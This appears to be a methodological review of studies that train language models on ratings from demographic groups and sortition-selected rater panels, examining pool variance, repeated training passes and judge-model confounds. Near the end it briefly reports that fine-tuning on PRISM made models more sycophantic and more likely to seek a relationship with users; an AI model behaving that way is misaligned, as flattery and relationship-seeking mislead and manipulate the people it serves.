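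Adding base models or seeds would not reduce pool variance, because all seven policies within each group learned from the same people's ratings. We can't estimate this variance from the published results, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to raise each p-value to 0.05. The table below gives the standard errors implied by the p-values and, in the last column, the required standard deviation between pools from the same group.

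| Comparison | Difference | Standard error without pool variance | Pool standard deviation that gives p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| White minus Black | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Female minus male | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

A spread of about one percentage point between pools would be enough in each case. It is unknown whether the real spread is that large, but it probably differs among the three comparisons. If individual raters vary equally in every group, pools of 138 people vary about 1.9 times as much as pools of 510, so the comparison by ethnicity is the most vulnerable to this variation and the comparison by gender is the least.

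The choice of outcomes adds to the problem. Ali and colleagues tested emotional awareness for politics and ethnicity, and toxicity for gender, because the same participants' ratings had differed significantly on these dimensions. Some of those differences may be peculiar to the people who took part, and the policies were then trained on those same ratings.

The training sets were not balanced on other traits either. The regression adjusts for country and age, but DPO used the unadjusted ratings. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, for example, the White arm contained many more ratings from Germans, who read translated responses. Comparing the two arms would then also compare countries and languages. The political groups have a similar weakness, because the researchers put Americans and Germans on a single liberal-to-conservative scale while acknowledging that such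 categories differ between the two countries.

### General knowledge as a check

The supplement contains a useful control that the researchers included for another purpose. They gave every policy 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, to show how capable the base models were. Ratings of tone should have almost no effect on these scores, so differences between arms give a rough idea of how much two policies differ for reasons unrelated to the raters' tastes. The table shows these differences in percentage points, calculated from the published scores:

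| Base model | Liberal minus conservative | White minus Black | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wizard-Vicuna 7B | −2.7 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Guanaco 3B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| WizardVicuna 3B | 0.3 | −2.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The differences in knowledge nearly cancel when averaged over seven base models. Someone who had trained only Qwen3 might have reported that liberal ratings make a model more knowledgeable, or the reverse if they had trained only Wizard-Vicuna 7B. The averages have standard errors of about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 points, so none is clearly different from zero, and all are well below the 3.5 to 4.9 points found for tone. This makes it less likely that training noise alone produced the main results.

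The MMLU check is lenient because training on ratings of tone changes tone far more than knowledge, so the tone scores are probably noisier than the MMLU scores. Two of the base models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give, so their differences may have little to do with training. MMLU scores also don't measure pool variance, because a pool that happens to contain unusually strict raters would change a policy's tone but not its knowledge of chemistry.

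A better control would be an outcome that the same judge scores and that training changes just as easily, but on which the groups agree. Toxicity in the policies trained on emotional-awareness ratings comes close, because it changed a lot during training but hardly differed between the groups. This is also evidence against a general fault in one group's training. Ali and colleagues take the lack of significant differences as proof that a policy learns a group's preferences without side effects on other dimensions. A non-significant result can't prove that, and for gender the experiment could not have detected the expected side effect.

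### What new pools would add

The experiment gives good evidence that training separately on these liberals' and these conservatives' ratings, prepared in this way, produced policies that GPT-4o-mini scored differently. Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A developer choosing between these two datasets could use that result. Showing that the liberal policy is more emotionally aware would require checking GPT-4o-mini's judgments, and attributing the difference to politics would require balanced training sets. A claim about liberals and conservatives in general would require more rater pools.

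For gender, the existing participants might be enough. Splitting the 510 men and 549 women into four pools each would give eight pools of roughly 130 people, with about 640 ratings per pool, close to the 690 per arm available for ethnicity, where the researchers found a difference. Comparing pools of the same gender would provide the missing estimate of pool variance. A first attempt could use just a few of the smaller base models.

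The 138 Black participants are too few to divide in the same way, because four pools of about 35 people would have only about 170 ratings each. Adding three pools of 138 people to each side of the comparison would require 828 new participants. At the study's rate of about $5.50 per person, this would cost roughly $4,500, though finding enough Black participants could take a long time.

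## Models trained on a representative panel or on the whole pool

Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of separate groups, while Sana, Wu and Wells started from one large, demographically skewed set of raters. In a February 2026 paper, Sana, Wu and Wells asked whether a model comes closer to the American public's values if its raters match the public in age, education, religion and other traits. A model trained on 145 matched raters beat one trained on all 1,394 in 61.8% of comparisons. But training also repeated the smaller group's preference pairs ten times as often, which could explain much of the difference.

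### Drawing a panel by lottery

Sortition is best known from citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people discuss a policy question. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Graduates accept more often than others, so a simple random draw from the pool would put too many of them on the panel. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw only panels that meet all of them.

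Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, each graduate has a 6% chance of a place and each non-graduate has a 25% chance. When the quotas cover several traits, many different lotteries can satisfy them, and some leave certain volunteers with almost no chance. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses the lottery that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In data from ten real assemblies, it gave every volunteer at least a quarter of the chance they would have had without quotas.

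Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN to select a panel of raters, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share among American adults, so a category that includes half of adults had to make up 45% to 55% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

### One panel, or everyone with weights

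The simpler of the two training schemes draws one panel and discards everyone else's ratings. If rater $i$ supplied $N_i$ pairs and $\ell_j$ is the DPO loss on pair $j$, the rater's average loss is

$$L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\ \text{from rater}\ i}\ell_j(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. Training on a panel $S$ of $k$ people minimises the average of their losses, so each member has an equal say however many pairs they supplied.

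The other scheme keeps all the ratings and weights each rater by $\pi_i$, the chance that the lottery would pick them. Since rater $i$ sits on a share $\pi_i$ of the panels that the lottery could draw, and these chances add up to $k$, the expected loss over panels is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta),$$

which is exactly the weighted loss. In the example above, 80 graduates with a weight of 0.0625 and 20 non-graduates with a weight of 0.25 each add up to five, as on the panel.

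The identity holds for the loss at any fixed set of weights, but it doesn't imply that the weighted model behaves like the average of the models that different panels would produce. Suppose 90% of members prefer response 1 in half of the possible panels and 50% prefer it in the other half. Models trained on these panels would learn reward gaps of 2.20 and 0, an average of 1.10. The weighted model would be trained on 70% support and learn a gap of 0.85.

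Still, both schemes are meant to represent the public, so that shared aim can't explain any large difference in their performance.

### Five models and 3,000 questions

The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant wrote an opening message, sometimes about their values or a controversial subject, and received up to four responses from different language models. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two of its responses at every later turn.

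PRISM's 8,011 conversations contain at most about 67,000 pairs, since four responses give six pairs and two give one. Sana and colleagues used 57,750, so they can't have dropped many pairs with nearly equal scores, which are probably noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt twice, at least 15 points apart. The search covered only large discrepancies, so it doesn't show how common they are.

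Sana and colleagues compared five versions of a Llama model that had not been instruction-tuned. One was the base model with no further training. The other four learned from the panel, the whole pool with weights, the whole pool without weights, and 230 American raters whom Kirk and colleagues had matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. DPO adjusted all the parameters of these four models, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 3,538 updates each.

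The test used 75 rules for AI systems from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on statements such as "The AI should not do X". Researchers had reworded these by hand as instructions for choosing between responses. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

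In the table, a model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat in a ranking. The passes are calculated from the number of updates and the size of each dataset.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Weighted pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
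| Whole pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. With 8 billion parameters, the panel model beat the whole-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons and the US-subset model in 57.6%. The weighted model beat the whole-pool model in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues also combined the rankings in several other ways, and the panel model always came first, but these results summarize the same answers, so they aren't further evidence about the raters.

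### Twenty passes or two

Models with more passes ranked higher. The panel model came first with 20 passes, the US-subset model second with 12, and the two models with two passes third and fourth.

The number of passes over the data could matter a great deal with PRISM. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a typical pair has only one rater and no conflicting labels. The reward gap on such a pair would grow without limit if training continued, so twenty passes can change the policy more than two, whoever did the rating. If much of what a policy learns from PRISM is how to give a clear, direct answer, GPT-5.2 might prefer the more strongly changed policy for reasons unrelated to demographics.

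The smallest model's results fit this account. Training on the whole PRISM pool raised its score by only 0.06 over the base model, while training on the panel raised it by 0.55, even though the pool includes the panel's members.

Sana and colleagues had a related worry, which was that the smaller datasets had simply changed the model more. They measured the change in the weights relative to the weights' original size,

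$$\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert_2},$$

and found that it was 15% larger for the panel model than for the whole-pool model, and 21% larger for the US-subset model. They then retrained the panel and US-subset models with fewer updates until the changes matched. These are the results for 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Updates | Passes | Relative change in weights | Score |
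|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 3,538 | 20 | 0.00275 | 2.459 |
| Panel, retrained | 2,200 | 12.5 | 0.00242 | 2.437 |
| US subset | 3,538 | 12 | 0.00291 | 2.118 |
| US subset, retrained | 2,100 | 7 | 0.00236 | 2.122 |
| Weighted pool | 3,538 | 2 | 0.00235 | 2.006 in both rounds |
| Whole pool | 3,538 | 2 | 0.00240 | 1.930, then 1.940 |

The order held, and the panel model's lead over the US-subset model shrank from 0.341 to 0.315. Sana and colleagues report that the weighted model's lead over the whole-pool model also fell, from 0.076 to 0.066, though they retrained neither of those models. That drop must come from the new round of judging, in which GPT-5.2 ranked the same two models against slightly different competitors, so it gives a rough idea of how much a score can change without retraining.

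Matching the models on how much their weights changed still left them with different numbers of passes over their training data, about 12.5, 7 and 2. The amount of weight change was also a poor explanation for the original ranking, since the US-subset model had changed the most and finished second. KL divergence from the base model would have been a better measure of change.

Repeated passes over the data alone can't explain why the panel beat the US subset. The retrained panel model and the original US-subset model both made about 12 passes over their data, and the panel model scored 0.32 higher. GPT-5.2 ranked the two models in separate rounds, but the scores of the three unchanged models moved by at most 0.01 between rounds.

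Repetition can still explain why both beat the whole pool. Cutting the passes by about 40% hardly affected either score, which suggests that any benefit from repetition levels off by about seven passes. Nobody tested the range between two and seven. Giving the panel two passes would fill the gap but take only about 350 updates, while giving the whole pool 20 passes would take about 35,000. Either way, the number of updates would differ tenfold.

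### Weighted against unweighted

The weighted and whole-pool models avoid this problem. They were trained on the same 57,750 pairs, with the same number of updates and passes, and their weights changed by amounts within 2% of each other. They differ mainly in how much each rater counted. Comparing them gave the smallest effect in the study, a win rate of 52.0% with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%.

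This comparison also changes two things at once. The weighted loss gives more influence to raters the lottery is more likely to select, and it divides each rater's weight by the number of pairs they supplied. The whole-pool model counted every pair equally, so raters who held longer conversations had more influence. A third model that gave every rater the same total weight, without the lottery's probabilities, would show how much of the two-point advantage comes from demographics.

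The paper also reports only one run for each dataset and model size, so the difference may partly reflect seed variation. The interval accounts only for the sampling of questions. Adding seed variation with a standard deviation of as little as 0.7 percentage points would widen it enough to reach 50%. The weighted model scored higher at all three sizes, but if the two models were equally good, all three results would favour the same one a quarter of the time by chance.

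Answer length could also affect a difference this small. GPT-5.2 preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of all comparisons. A preference that strong could produce the weighted model's whole two-point advantage only if that model wrote the longer answer in about 77% of cases. It couldn't account for the panel model's 11.8-point lead.

The panel and weighted models, which have the same target population, differed by 0.45 in score, six times as much as the weighted and whole-pool models, which don't. Arranging the results by quotas and by number of raters shows which model is missing:

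| | No quotas | American quotas |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,394 raters, 2 passes | 1.93 | 2.01 |
| 145 raters, about 20 passes | Not reported | 2.46 |

If the two influences are additive, a model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas would score about 2.38. Representativeness would then account for about a seventh of the panel model's lead over the whole-pool model, and the rest would come from training on fewer people's ratings more often or from luck. But the influences may not be additive, because repeated passes could strengthen whatever preferences the quotas bring in. Quotas would then matter more for a small panel than for the whole pool.

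The weighted model's lead doubled from the smallest model size to the largest, while the whole-pool model's lead over the base model grew sevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.44. Any PRISM training seems to have had more effect at the largest size, so the doubling is weak evidence that representativeness matters more at scale.

### One draw of 145 people

All three panel models were trained on the same lottery draw, so their agreement is not evidence that another draw would have done as well. On a question that divides the pool evenly, the share of supporters in a random group of 145 has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Quotas on the seven traits reduce this variation only to the extent that the traits predict the answer.

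Kirk and colleagues' experiments with PRISM suggest that such variation matters. They ranked the 21 language models that had supplied the responses, using ratings from repeated draws of 100 participants. The rankings were noisy, with no clear winner among the top ten. In another experiment, each small group of British or American participants chose the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 representative people generally chose better than groups of 10, 20 or 50. In the sortition study, by contrast, the smallest dataset gave the best model. Choosing an existing model isn't the same as training one, but this difference in results is another reason to suspect that the panel's advantage came partly from how training used the data.

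The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members had taken part in PRISM's American study, while 27 came from the British one and the rest from elsewhere. If the panel model did well because its raters shared the American public's values, we might have expected the all-American subset to do even better. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN includes more people with rare combinations of traits. The panel's quotas also covered education and religion, which Kirk and colleagues hadn't used to match the American sample. The panel model may have done well for either of these reasons, or because of a lucky draw.

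A new panel changes the training prompts as well as the raters. Older PRISM participants talked more about elections and travel, and people outside the United States asked less about abortion than Americans did. Raters also influenced the later responses, because each conversation continued with the model they had scored highest. Any of these differences could affect how a policy answers questions about the 75 rules.

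The published intervals include none of this. The intervals for the scores are also calculated as if five rankings of the same answers by the same judge model were independent. Resampling whole questions could make those intervals up to 2.2 times as wide.

A random panel of 145 raters, drawn from the PRISM pool without quotas, would fill the empty cell in the table. It would supply about 6,000 pairs, so 3,538 updates would make about 19 passes over the data, nearly the same as for the sortition panel. By the identity above, its expected loss equals that of the whole pool with every rater counted equally. If the random panel scored about 2.4, that would suggest the advantage comes from small datasets and repetition. A score near 1.9 would be good evidence that it comes from the quotas, or at least from this particular panel.

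Telling those last two apart requires several panels of each kind. Five sortition panels and five random ones would be enough for a permutation test. Two random panels would share about 15 members, so their results would be nearly independent given the pool. Sana and colleagues have released their scripts, and each of their runs used a single GPU, so ten runs with the 1-billion-parameter model would be modest work.

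### Later work on PRISM

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later conference version of the study, adds tests of panel size, other ways to weight raters, and a second preference dataset. It concludes that correcting for demographics is useful but that the results depend on the dataset. The panel gave the best result on PRISM, while weighting was more competitive where drawing a panel meant discarding much more high-quality data. This fits the view that, because both schemes have the same demographic target, the choice between them is mostly about how much data to keep.

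As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest experiment is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to several models without knowing which was which. Apart from some larger prompted versions, the models were all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama that already followed instructions. Participants preferred a model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings to the original Llama. A version that also adapted to each person's own past ratings did only marginally better.

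Most of the benefit therefore came simply from training on PRISM, and little came from identifying which rater gave each rating. This is consistent with the small difference between the weighted and whole-pool models. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. More passes over PRISM might strengthen these tendencies, but GPT-5.2's rankings don't show whether they did.

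Comparing the models with opinion surveys would come closer to testing what representativeness is supposed to achieve. Oh and colleagues gave their reward models questions from an international opinion survey and checked whether the scores for the possible answers matched the answers people in each country had chosen. Researchers could test the sortition study's policies the same way, by comparing the probability they give each answer with the American results. A policy that had only learned to write better answers would gain little on such a test.

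The other improvement would be to use human judges. The 530 PRISM-X participants earned £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. A similar sum could pay a representative sample of Americans to compare answers from the sortition, random-panel and weighted models directly.
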